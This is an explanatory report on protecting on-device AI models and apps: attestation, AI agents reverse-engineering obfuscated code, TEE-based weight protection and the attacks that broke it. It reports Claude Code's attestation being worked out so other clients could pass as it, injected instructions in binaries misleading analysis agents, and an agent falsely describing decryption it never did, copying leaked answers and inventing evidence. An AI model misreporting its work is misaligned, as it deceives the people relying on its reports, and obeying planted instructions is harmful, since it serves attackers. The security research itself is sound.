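The same kind of leak affects other devices that prove their identity with a key. In October 2026 Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, announced that it would destroy 18,835 of them. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that a breach of Keystone's website had exposed the key used to verify devices, which let counterfeits pass as genuine.

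### Browsers, desktop programs and Claude Code

A website has far fewer ways to detect tampering than a phone app, because its scripts run in a browser where the user can pause or edit them, or use an extension to replace them. A page can list the expected hash of each script, and the browser will refuse to run a script that doesn't match. This protects visitors if somebody tampers with the server that supplies the script, but visitors can still change the page themselves.

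In 2023 Google proposed letting websites request attestation about a visitor's browser and device, but dropped the plan later that year after heavy criticism. Critics feared that sites would shut out less common browsers and operating systems. Mozilla has faced a similar objection over Play Integrity, which it added to Firefox for Android. In *Use Android Hardware Attestation instead of Google Play Integrity API*, posted on Mozilla's bug tracker, celenity objected to the extra dependence on Google and asked for Android's own hardware attestation. Either method would check the browser app, but the scripts on a page could still be edited.

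Desktop programs written in .NET or Java are in a similar position. Windows can check a program's signature, but the PC's owner can usually run an unsigned copy. .NET's "strong names" are signatures that identify components, but Microsoft warns developers not to rely on them for security. A Java program runs on a Java installation that the user can modify. Many PCs have a security chip that can attest to how the computer started, but Windows has no widely available equivalent of Play Integrity's verdict on an individual app.

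Anthropic nevertheless tried to check that requests came from Claude Code. It wanted subscribers to use their paid plans only through its own software, and in January 2026 its servers began blocking logins from other programs. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) describes the client attestation that helped enforce this. Claude Code's JavaScript put a row of zeros in each request, and native code beneath the JavaScript then replaced the zeros with a short hash of the whole request. If someone ran the same JavaScript without that native code, the request would still contain the zeros and the server would reject it.

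The scheme used no protected hardware or outside party, so it was much weaker than attestation on a phone. The native code used a fast checksum that wasn't designed for security. The checksum started from a fixed number, or seed, that was the same for every user of a given version. Less than a day after the source code leaked, the programmer Jay Guthrie announced that the method had been worked out. Other programs could then calculate the right value and pass as Claude Code.

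According to Guthrie's announcement, the algorithm came from the compiled program, which every user already had, though AkitaOnRails blames the leak. The leaked source probably just made the algorithm easier to find. A stronger hash wouldn't have solved the problem, because the program would still have to contain everything needed to calculate it. Anthropic changed the seed with each version, but the new seed shipped with the program.

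## How far AI agents get against protected software

Students and professional analysts did the reverse engineering in most obfuscation experiments, but attackers can now hand much of that work to an AI agent. A reverse-engineering agent is a language model connected to the tools a human analyst would use: decompilers, debuggers, disassemblers (which list a program's machine instructions) and emulators (which imitate another kind of processor or device). The model chooses a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. The model can also write and run its own scripts. This loop continues until the agent gives an answer or runs out of time, money or context (the amount of text the model can consider at once).

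A chatbot that only reads pasted code can't run anything, so it is a much weaker attacker than an agent. Some of the results that look most reassuring to developers come from tests of chatbots.

### Twenty-four competition tasks

*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara et al., NDSS security conference workshop, February 2026) tested three agents on 24 tasks from hacking competitions. In each task, the agent had to find a secret string that a small Linux program checked or revealed. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

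ChatGPT solved 19 tasks, Claude Code 15 and Codex 14. When the researchers reran Claude Code and Codex without the decompiler, Claude Code solved 17 and Codex 14, so protections that only make decompilers fail would probably do little to stop these agents. The agents worked mostly from the machine instructions and used the decompiler to navigate the code. Claude Code solved one task only without the decompiler, whose output wrongly showed the program calling a decoy function that never runs.

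From the logs of failed attempts, the researchers identified four weaknesses. The agents expected code to resemble their training data, accepted tool output or their own guesses as fact, lost track of earlier evidence in long runs, and stuck to plans that weren't working. Different protections tended to bring out different weaknesses:

| Protection | What it disrupts | How agents typically failed |
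|---|---|---|
| Concealment, such as packing or blocking debuggers | Observing the program | They lost track of evidence after many failed observations |
| Complication, such as flattening or a private instruction set | Understanding the code | They chose a standard method that didn't fit, then kept using it |
| Misdirection, such as decoys and false names | Understanding the code | They accepted an early false clue and explained away the evidence against it |

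None of these protections worked reliably. The agents copied packed code from memory after the program unpacked it, and they removed a debugger check. Eight tasks used a private instruction set, and the agents solved six of them by writing their own emulators or disassemblers. One of the two tasks they failed used a modified version of an open-source WebAssembly engine with scrambled instruction numbers. Human solvers compared it with the published source code, while the agents tried to work out the changes from the program alone.

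Combining protections made much more difference. Six tasks used at least two of the three types. With the decompiler, Claude Code solved 15 of the other 18 tasks and Codex solved 14, but neither solved any of these six. ChatGPT solved three of the six. Few human teams solved them, so they may have been harder for other reasons. An agent would also have much more code to search in a commercial app than in a small competition program.

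### Hidden strings in ARM programs

An attacker who wants a prompt or an access key from an app has to find a hidden string. Quarkslab reports that it tested agents on this task after a customer claimed that language models had made obfuscation pointless (Salim, 2026).

The agent was Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 in most sessions and Opus 5 in the later ones. Quarkslab compiled its test programs for ARM phone processors but ran the agent on a PC with a different type of processor, so the agent had to emulate a program to run it. One program contained three short strings, and the other contained six, each encrypted with AES under a key calculated from a master key. Quarkslab built versions with protections ranging from none to a full set that included flattening, opaque predicates and mixed boolean-arithmetic.

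Agents had been taking about 45 minutes on average to recover strings from protected code, so Quarkslab set a time limit of 80 minutes. Quarkslab would have counted a protection as successful if the agent ran out of time, gave up or stopped at a wrong answer.

The agents nearly always found the encrypted data and the code that decrypted it, then copied that code into a Python script and ran it, or emulated the program if copying looked too difficult. Quarkslab says the agents bypassed every protection and that it never saw one defeat a protection directly.

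That slightly understates what they did. In one session, the agent noticed that the disguised arithmetic producing a string gave the same result whatever the value of a variable x. A simple expression with this property is

(~x & c) + (x & c) = c

where ~x swaps every 0 and 1 in x. Wherever c has a 1, exactly one of the two terms also has a 1, so the sum is always c. With c = 5 (binary 101) and x = 3 (binary 011), the terms are 4 and 1. Having found this, the agent could ignore the flattened control flow and calculate the string directly, which comes close to undoing the protection.

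The agents' descriptions of their work were less reliable than their answers. In several sessions, the agent delivered a script whose description mentioned an emulator, but the script contained no emulator and only printed the right string. In another test, the researchers accidentally left a list of the hidden strings in the agent's workspace. The agent copied the strings and described an AES decryption that it never carried out.

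A related test used an Android app that had to authenticate itself to a server. The agent couldn't forge the required code because it depended on a value that only the server had. The agent then discovered that the server was running on the same machine and read the files there. It couldn't have done this if the server had been in a data centre.

Quarkslab also added runtime checks. Some test file permissions or raise unusual signals, which repeatedly led the agent to conclude that the program was spyware. The agent then built on that mistake in later steps of the analysis, sometimes inventing evidence.

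Quarkslab calls the experiment exploratory and reports neither the number of runs nor a success rate for each protection. Its conclusion that obfuscation still works also suits its business, though it admits that a program containing everything needed to produce its secrets is "broken by design".

### Models that read code but can't run it

Promon's *The State of Code Obfuscation Against AI* (2026) reports much more systematic results, but for models without tools. Promon, which also sells app protection, wrote 200 C programs of 15 to 70 lines and protected them with O-LLVM. It gave each program, as machine instructions or decompiled code, to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for clean C code that did the same thing. Promon counted a success only if the result compiled and matched the original's output on every test input.

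The table shows average success rates for ARM (phone) and x86 (PC) code. Instruction substitution replaces simple arithmetic with longer equivalents.

| Protection | ARM, decompiled | ARM, instructions | x86, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 63.7% | 74.0% |
| Instruction substitution | 77.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| Fake branches | 73.6% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| Flattening | 55.0% | 33.9% | 52.3% |
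| Flattening and fake branches | 42.4% | 21.0% | 32.8% |
| All three | 26.1% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

Layering also worked here, since instruction substitution did little alone but cut the success rate on ARM instructions from 21.0% to 8.5% when added to the other two protections.

Promon emphasises the 8.5% because phones use ARM processors. But an attacker can decompile ARM code with the free tool Ghidra, as Promon did, and would choose the best model instead of an average one. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 50% of the decompiled programs with all three protections.

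These models have improved quickly. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025), an earlier Promon study, reported that every model tested failed when one short x86 function had all three protections. Less than a year later, the best models handled 20% to 36% of such x86 code.

A JavaScript benchmark from May 2026 looks even better for developers. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, hid an internet address in each of 336 programs, using 12 levels of concealment. Four of the five models found the address every time through the first four levels, which included renaming, unused code and flattening. From the fifth level on, the programs stored the address encrypted, and success fell almost to zero, even though the key and decryption code were in the same file.

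The paper attributes this to a basic weakness in how language models handle encrypted data. A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't run the decryption code. They were also old, mostly from 2024, and were prompted to give only the answer, so they couldn't work it out step by step.

An agent can get past this obstacle if it can run the code. In *AI Agents defeat obfuscated JavaScript in 10 minutes*, Savchenko gave Claude Code two demonstration files from obfuscator makers. One, from a free tool, used encrypted strings and a private instruction set. Claude Code first wrote an 883-line script to imitate the decoding steps, but the script failed on a custom data format. It then added about 48 lines of logging to the obfuscated program and ran it, so that the program decoded itself. Claude Code recovered the source in about 10 minutes, and the source of the second file, a commercial example,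 in about 20.

Savchenko makes a competing obfuscator, and the original programs were only 13 and 5 lines long. A commenter on Savchenko's forum post about the test, *Deobfuscating two JS obfuscators (VM bytecode + control-flow flattening) with Claude Code*, objected that somebody had already deobfuscated the commercial product, so the model could have learned from that work.

### What an analysis costs

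Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* measured the price of each attempt. In April 2026, Elastic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 versions of a small password checker protected with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. The model could use a disassembler and write scripts, but couldn't run the program. A second copy of the model stopped attempts that were making no progress.

| Protection | Result | Cost | Time |
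|---|---|---|---|
| None | Solved | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| Disguised arithmetic | Solved | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
| Flattening | Solved | $1.27 | 7 minutes |
| Virtualization | Solved | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Flattening and disguised arithmetic | Solved | $1.47 | 8 minutes |
| The same, at the strongest settings | Solved | $6.60 | 35 minutes |
| Two layers of virtualization | Not solved | About $6 | Stopped early |

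Opus 4.6 solved eight of the 20 versions that Elastic could evaluate. One of the eight had no protection, so Opus solved seven of the 19 protected versions. It failed on all seven versions with the heaviest combinations of protections.

The costs seem to come from single runs, so small differences mean little. For example, defeating virtualization cost $6.00 at ordinary settings and $5.07 at the strongest. Elastic analyses malware and would benefit from weaker obfuscation, so it has less reason than Promon or Quarkslab to exaggerate how hard obfuscation is to defeat.

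### Obfuscation aimed at agents

In a one-week project, Elastic's researchers also used Opus 4.6 to build protections against itself. One protection wrapped the password checker in 100,000 layers of encryption. A PC could unwrap them in about 55 milliseconds, but the agent couldn't run the program, so it had to imitate every step in Python and reached its $10 limit after 56 minutes. An agent that could run the program would have got past this protection easily.

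Another protection scattered the password check across 20 of 3,000 similar functions. The agent solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56. Every function chose the next one with the same instructions, so the agent found the whole path with a single search. The researchers then varied those instructions and added 91 decoys to the path. The agent failed after about 46 minutes and $8.83.

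The third was a working encryption program with the password check hidden behind altered library code. Earlier versions failed to stop the agent, but the seventh succeeded even when the prompt told the agent to look for something hidden. Elastic doubts that this trick would delay a skilled human for five minutes.

False names are easier to add. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave parts of a JavaScript program wrong names, such as "attraction" for a repelling force, before obfuscating it. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the wrong names in its cleaned-up code in all 12 runs of one test, including some with explicit warnings to check them, though its comments often described the calculations correctly. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation, the wrong names appeared in at most 20% of runs, so an attacker can remove most of the effect by changing one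 sentence of the prompt.

Developers can also plant instructions for the agent in a program's text strings. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) generated such strings automatically and misled an agent that used Ghidra. Elastic's attempts to mislead Opus 4.6 this way all failed.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested two models on programs containing planted text that suggested an unsafe action. The models proposed that action in 35 of 40 cases, and never with clean programs. Marking the program's text as data reduced this to 15 cases. A separate check on every action the models proposed then blocked all 15 without blocking any of the analyst's real requests.

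Quarkslab recommends combining two older defences, keys bound to the environment and believable wrong answers. This should exploit agents' tendency to stop at a plausible answer, but Quarkslab doesn't report testing the full design. *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering*, a 2026 Recon talk, instead suggests protections that span the whole program and vary from place to place, so that an agent can't solve one function and apply the same method everywhere.

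### Whether higher costs still protect an app

Quarkslab argues that obfuscation still multiplies the attacker's costs, while agents let an attacker run more analyses in parallel. In Elastic's tests, the strongest settings for flattening and disguised arithmetic raised the cost of examining a program about 15 times, from $0.43 to $6.60. Examining 10,000 programs of that size would cost $66,000 instead of $4,300, which might well make the project pointless.

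A rival who wants the logic of one photo app would hardly notice an extra $6. Writing about security products, TrustedSec's *the defensive stack is exposed* calls logic that protects only because it is hard to inspect "temporary friction". Cheap attempts also add up. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, Promon's average for ARM instructions with all three protections, then 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

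1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a function once will often do so again. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 competition tasks and found that few failed attempts succeeded with a larger budget. Most failures came when the agent had to understand what the code did. The attacker also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy with an access key, because it either works or doesn't, but harder with a believable false threshold.

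One or two ordinary protections add too little cost to stop a determined attacker. Layering many protections is more promising because it often made the agents fail outright, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any tested.

Newer models are already much better at reading unprotected programs. In *CREBench* (April 2026), the best model scored 64 out of 100 on cryptographic programs, against 92 for human experts. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were competitive with the best human analysts on two small programs. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so an attacker doesn't need a provider's permission to use it.

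These agents retrieved large amounts of code and rarely returned to it, which works less well on large programs. Doria and colleagues calculated that 1.9% to 39.1% of real programs, depending on the type, were too long to fit in a context of a million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) when decompiled. Obfuscation that makes code several times longer would push more programs over that limit.

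Smaller models are also improving at obfuscated code. *OASIF* (2026) presents a training method that raised one free model's success rate on code protected with VMProtect from 32.9% to 49.8%. On Themida, another commercial product, the rate rose only from 8.7% to 14.5%.

Neither Doria and colleagues nor *CREBench* set out to test obfuscation. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that many studies exclude obfuscated programs because they are difficult for models. The newest models' scores on ordinary programs may therefore be weak evidence of how they would do against a heavily protected app.

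## Keeping part of the model in protected hardware or on a server

An AI agent can work through disguised code because all of it is on the attacker's machine. The developer can instead keep some of the model where the attacker can't read it, either in a protected part of the device's processor or on a server.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor whose memory the main operating system cannot read. Encryption and obfuscation only delay an attacker who can read an app's memory, whereas the hardware blocks attempts to read the TEE's memory, even if the attacker has full administrative rights over the phone.

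Most phones have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. Android and its apps run in the normal world. The secure world runs its own small operating system and a few programs, such as a key manager. Secure boot loads only secure-world software that the manufacturer has approved, so rooting Android doesn't let the owner add a program to the secure world.

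A protected virtual machine provides similar isolation through a hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating system that controls which pages of memory the system can access. The hypervisor gives some pages to the model and removes Android's access to them. It also has to stop other hardware, such as the graphics processor, from reading those pages directly.

A TEE hides a model's weights, but its score still reaches the app as an ordinary number. An attacker can change the score there, or call the model through the app as DeMistify did. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so it gives little protection against someone who can read the memory chips.

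### Why large models strain a TEE

TrustZone suits small jobs such as storing keys. A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 GB of memory at one byte per weight, while phones have at most 24 GB for everything. TrustZone can also protect only a few regions of memory, typically eight, and each must be one unbroken stretch. On a phone that has been running for a while, free memory is scattered, so the system has to move other data to make room.

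*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it took to allocate 8 GB of memory on a development board with 16 GB, half of it in use. Allocating a single contiguous block took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory.

A bigger problem is that a model in the secure world normally can't use the neural processor. Manufacturers normally assign that processor to the normal world because photo and speech apps need it, so the model has to run on the main processor. On the same board, the calculations for a 128-token prompt took 30.06 seconds on the main processor and 1.94 seconds on the neural processor. Moving the neural processor's driver into the secure world would add tens of thousands of lines of code there, any of which could contain a security flaw.

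### The whole model inside

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs an entire language model in TrustZone. The model file stays in ordinary storage, encrypted with a key that only the TEE can unlock. The model always uses its layers in the same order, so TZ-LLM loads and decrypts later layers while the processor works on earlier ones. TZ-LLM leaves the neural processor's scheduling and power management to the normal driver and adds only about 1,000 lines of code to the TEE to start protected jobs and collect the results.

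The researchers tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on a development board. On three sets of realistic prompts, protection made the first token take 5.2% to 28.3% longer and slowed generation of the rest by 1.3% to 4.9%.

The comparison somewhat favors TZ-LLM, because the unprotected version also had to load its weights from storage for every request. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the paper reports that TZ-LLM's overhead on the first token is 2.5 to 3.7 times for short chat prompts and 8.1% to 21.2% for tasks with longer prompts. Leaving some weights in secure memory between requests reduces the delay but takes memory from other apps.

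TZ-LLM also loads all parts of a model, even if each token uses only some of them, so Apple's 20-billion-parameter model would probably lose much of its advantage.

FlexServe adds a hypervisor to TrustZone so that the model can use scattered memory pages. The operating system can still allocate and reclaim those pages, but it can't read them while the model is using them. The first token arrived 10.05 times faster than with a simple TrustZone design, and 2.44 times faster than with one that already used overlapped loading and the neural processor. Both comparisons are with protected designs, so they don't show how much protection slows the model.

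TZ-LLM rejected a hypervisor because it slowed other apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. FlexServe limits this slowdown by switching off the extra checks when no protected model is running. *ASGARD*, another design based on virtual machines, includes the accelerator in the protected area and reports almost no slowdown.

Models run much faster with access to an accelerator. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that a model running entirely inside an ordinary TEE takes 112 times as long as normal.

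### Only the sensitive parts inside

Many apps use a retrained public model. For these apps, *No Privacy Left Outside*, by Zhang, Gong and colleagues, presents TEESlice, in which the developer leaves the public model unchanged and puts all the private training into small added slices. The public model runs outside the TEE and the slices run inside, so someone who copies everything outside gets a model they could have downloaded anyway. But the developer must plan the split before training and can't apply TEESlice to a finished model.

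Many developers retrain language models by adding small sets of weights, called adapters, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Keeping every adapter in a trusted execution environment (TEE) requires constant communication with the processor outside it. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore protects only the adapters that would help a thief most.

TensorShield chooses which blocks of weights to protect in a similar way. Huang and colleagues report that it is nearly as secure as keeping the whole model inside a TEE and up to 25.35 times faster than earlier TEE designs. Profiling the hardware beforehand takes between 23 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes.

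NNSplitter hides far less. It changes about 0.002% of the weights in the shipped model, and the TEE holds the information needed to correct them. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy falls to 10% without the corrections.

An attacker can make a nearly as accurate copy of the model without the missing values. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, compared the shipped weights with the public model, replaced the ones that looked wrong with public values, and retrained the result on at most 1% of the original amount of training data. Their copies averaged 90.54% accuracy across ten combinations of models and tasks. The same retraining gave 91.11% when it started from the true weights and 62.51% from the public model.

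### Disguised weights outside, corrections inside

A third approach disguises the weights and gives the heavy calculations to a fast processor outside the TEE. A simple layer computes each output by multiplying the inputs by a list of weights, called a weight vector, and adding the results. If the TEE doubles every weight in a vector before sending it out, the outside processor returns twice the right answer. The TEE then halves that answer, so it does one division per output instead of hundreds or thousands of multiplications.

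Several designs disguise weights by multiplying each vector by a secret number, shuffling the order of the vectors, or both. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* that this isn't enough if the private model began as a public one. Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches each shipped vector to a public one by its direction. This works because retraining barely changes a vector's direction, and scaling and shuffling don't change it at all.

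Here is a layer with three weight vectors. The shipped version shuffles the private vectors and multiplies them by 2, 0.5 and 3:

| Public model | Private model | Shipped, in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 4, 0) | (3.2, 4, 0) | (8, 0.4, 6) |
| B = (0, 3, 4) | (0, 3, 4.2) | (1.6, 2, 0) |
| C = (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0.2, 3) | (0, 9, 12.6) |

The attacker compares directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

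cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the two lengths. For (8, 0.4, 6) and C, the top is 32 + 0 + 18 = 50. The lengths are 10.008 and 5, so the similarity is 50 / 50.04, or 0.999. The full set of comparisons leaves no doubt about the order:

| Shipped vector | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C |
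|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0.4, 6) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (1.6, 2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| (0, 9, 12.6) | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The first shipped vector is about twice as long as C, so the attacker halves it and gets (4, 0.2, 3). This is the private vector, including the 0.2 that the developer's training added.

Real models are even easier to match. Wang and colleagues found that the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) averaged 0.0006 between a private vector and its public original, and 0.80 between the private vector and the next closest public one. ArrowMatch then trained the recovered model briefly to correct the lengths. Against five published disguises, its copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without seeing the weights, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

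The attack requires a public model related to the protected one. If a company trains its model from scratch and never publishes a version, the attacker has nothing to match it against, but few app developers can afford to train from scratch.

### ArrowCloak's repair

The same researchers proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, that changes the directions too. The TEE picks a secret vector v and adds a different multiple of it to each weight vector. If w is a private vector, and p and q are secret numbers chosen for it, the app ships

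p × w + q × v

In the example, let v be (0, 0, 10) and let q be 5, 3 and 2 for the three vectors. The shipped vectors become (8, 0.4, 56), (1.6, 2, 30) and (0, 9, 32.6). All three now look most like B, so ArrowMatch fails.

The TEE can still correct the answers with little computation. For the input (1, 1, 1), the outside processor adds up the first vector and returns 64.4. The TEE calculates the answer for v, which is 10, subtracts 5 × 10 from 64.4 to get 14.4, and halves that to get 7.2, the same answer the private vector (4, 0.2, 3) gives. The TEE calculates the answer for v only once per input, however many weight vectors the layer has.

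On a PC with Intel's SGX, another kind of TEE, ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times faster than running the whole model inside the TEE. It added 46% overhead compared with the same split without a disguise. Communication and correction can take up most of the running time in such designs. When Zhou and colleagues timed one block of a small language model in a Python prototype of ArrowCloak, the graphics processor worked for about 6 of the 923 milliseconds.

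ArrowCloak lasted about a year before Liu, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) that it pulls every vector in the same direction. An attacker can find that shared direction with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, and then ignore it. The estimate would be rough with only three vectors, but the error was at most 0.032 degrees in the real layers where the researchers measured it.

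In the example, ignoring v means ignoring the third number. The shipped vectors become (8, 0.4), (1.6, 2) and (0, 9), and the public ones become (3, 4), (0, 3) and (4, 0). The directions match again. The attacker then compares each shipped vector with its public partner to estimate how much of v to subtract.

This loses a little information. For B, the attacker recovers (0, 3, 4) instead of (0, 3, 4.2), because along v the private value is mixed with the mask and only the public value is available. The loss had little practical effect. Liu and colleagues recovered at least 99.92% of the matches in six tests, and their copies of three classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs. The attack on one model took under 12 seconds and needed no queries or training data.

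ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that breaking it meant solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues showed that this reasoning is backwards. Rewriting ArrowCloak to resemble Learning with Errors doesn't show that an attacker has to solve that problem, and Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak without solving it.

Using several secret vectors hides more of each weight vector, but the TEE has to correct for all of them. Liu and colleagues tested this on a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, and calculated the extra work from operation counts:

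| Secret vectors | Copy agrees with the original | Correction work, as a share of running every protected multiplication in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

By the time the copy is no better than guessing, the TEE might as well run those multiplications itself.

A month later, Zhou and colleagues published a single attack that worked on ArrowCloak, NNSplitter and three other disguises. Some of these designs regularly change their secret numbers as a precaution, but this helped the attack because it could compare several disguises of the same weights. The researchers also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes several private vectors into each shipped one. Their copies of models protected this way were no more accurate than those an attacker could make without the weights, but they tested the disguise only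 against the attack they had built for the older designs.

GroupCover also mixes vectors, which changes their directions, but undoing the mixing takes much more work inside the TEE. If it divided a layer into four groups, the TEE would do roughly a quarter of the original multiplication.

Amulet, by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), disguises the whole model at once, so the outside processor can run it from start to finish. The TEE only disguises the input and restores the output, instead of stepping in at every layer. A disguise that mixes a layer's outputs can't be undone after ReLU, as shown earlier, so Amulet hides the numbers in a larger matrix during such steps. The extra calculation makes it 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected model. Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. Neither of the 2026 attacks targeted Amulet, but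 ArrowCloak's history is a reason to be cautious about such proofs until others have checked them.

Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude in *SLIM* that existing disguises are either secure or fast, but not both, and the evidence so far supports them.

### What independent developers can use

Someone who only publishes an app cannot deploy most of these designs. TZ-LLM changes the TEE's operating system and FlexServe installs a hypervisor, and normally only a device maker can do either.

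| Platform | Open to independent developers | Usually reserved for platform and device makers |
|---|---|---|
| Android | Keys in protected hardware, attestation | Programs in TrustZone, protected virtual machines |
| iOS | Keys in Apple's Secure Enclave, encrypted Core ML models | Programs in the Secure Enclave |
| Windows | Protected enclaves for small native libraries on supported PCs, without graphics or neural processors | Changes to the hypervisor that isolates them |
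| Browsers | Keys that a page's scripts can use but not export | Protected decoders, which handle video but not models |

The keys in the second column can unlock a model, but the model then runs in ordinary memory. Windows is the exception, since a developer could run a small model, or the sensitive part of a larger one, inside an enclave. A .NET or Java program would have to call the enclave through a separate native library. Intel's newer consumer processors lack SGX, which ArrowCloak used.

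Huang and colleagues found in July 2026 that developers still had no widely adopted way to run models in a TEE on phones. Each model format, engine and accelerator needs its own support. Newer hardware from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA removes some of the limits, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that limited availability is holding back its use. Graphics processors with mature TEE support are mostly in data centres, where the developer already controls the machine.

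### Moving the model or a few layers to a server

For most independent developers, the practical way to keep weights secret is therefore to store them on a server. If the whole model runs there, the phone receives only its answers, but the app loses the privacy, offline use and low running costs of a local model.

A developer could reduce the computing bill by keeping only the last few layers on the server. The phone runs the earlier layers and sends their output to the server, which finishes the calculation. This works poorly for language models because they produce one token at a time, and the phone has to contact the server for each one.

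The traffic is easy to estimate. Assume that:

- the model passes 4,096 numbers per token from layer to layer, as Llama 3 8B does, at two bytes each
- the prompt has 500 tokens and the answer has 200
- the phone uploads 10 megabits per second, and a round trip to the server takes 50 milliseconds

Each token then needs 8,192 bytes, which take about 6.6 milliseconds to send. The prompt takes 3.3 seconds to upload, including one round trip, and produces the first token of the answer. The other 199 tokens add 56.6 milliseconds each, or 11.3 seconds in all. The network delay totals almost 15 seconds, on top of the time both machines spend calculating.

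| | Whole model on the phone | Last layers on the server | Whole model on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data uploaded in this example | None | 5.7 MB | About 2 KB of text |
| Network delay | None | About 15 seconds over the whole answer | About 0.05 seconds before the answer starts |
| What the developer's server receives | Nothing | Intermediate numbers | The user's text |
| Developer's computing cost per request | None | A few layers | The whole model |
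| Works offline | Yes | No | No |

A split language model therefore uploads almost 3,000 times as much data as one that runs entirely on a server. It also gives the user less privacy than it seems to, because the developer also has the phone's layers and may be able to reconstruct the text from the intermediate numbers.

The missing layers may not be hard to replace either. If the model was built from a public one, an attacker can replace them with the public model's last layers and retrain those. As with TEESlice, the split protects the model best when everything that private training changed stays on the protected side.

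Splitting suits image models better, because each picture needs only one exchange with the server. If the photo app's filter sent 2,048 numbers to the server, at two bytes each, the network would add about 53 milliseconds per picture. That delay is acceptable for checking a photo before the user sends it. Live background blur at 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, so the blur model has to stay on the phone.

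## What a perfectly hidden model still reveals, and how copies are traced

ArrowCloak failed because its disguise left a pattern in the weights. Cryptographers have asked whether anyone could hide a program so completely that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs, an ideal they call a virtual black box.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) defines obfuscation by comparing two attackers. One has the obfuscated program and can inspect, change and run it. The other can only send the program inputs and receive its answers. The obfuscation succeeds if the first attacker can't efficiently learn anything that the second couldn't.

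Hardly any program could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because the reader can always produce a working copy of the obfuscated program and the questioner usually can't. Barak and colleagues therefore require only that the reader be no better than the questioner at answering yes-or-no questions about the program. Even perfect obfuscation in this sense would leave the photo app's filter as easy to copy and run as any other file.

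### A program that no obfuscator can hide

Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve even this weaker goal for every program. Their proof starts with two secret random numbers, α and β, each 128 bits long, and two small programs:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input.
- D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

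Suppose somebody might have replaced C with a program Z that always outputs 0. The questioner can't tell, because C and Z differ only on the input α, and even a billion billion guesses would find α with a probability of about 3 in 10²¹. D doesn't help either, because it needs C's code, which the questioner doesn't have.

The reader does have that code, however scrambled, and can give it to D, which outputs 1 for C and 0 for Z. The reader thus learns something the questioner couldn't. No obfuscator can prevent this, because an obfuscated program must still work.

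The proof joins C and D into a single program that nobody can hide, with a switch that selects between them. The full argument needs extra steps because the obfuscated C may be too long for D to accept as input. Barak and colleagues also constructed programs whose entire source code anyone can rebuild from any working version. They constructed encryption schemes whose key anyone can extract from any program that encrypts with it, so no white-box method can protect every cipher.

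Under widely believed assumptions, the result holds even if the obfuscator only has to handle shallow circuits of threshold gates, which are simple programs closely related to neural networks.

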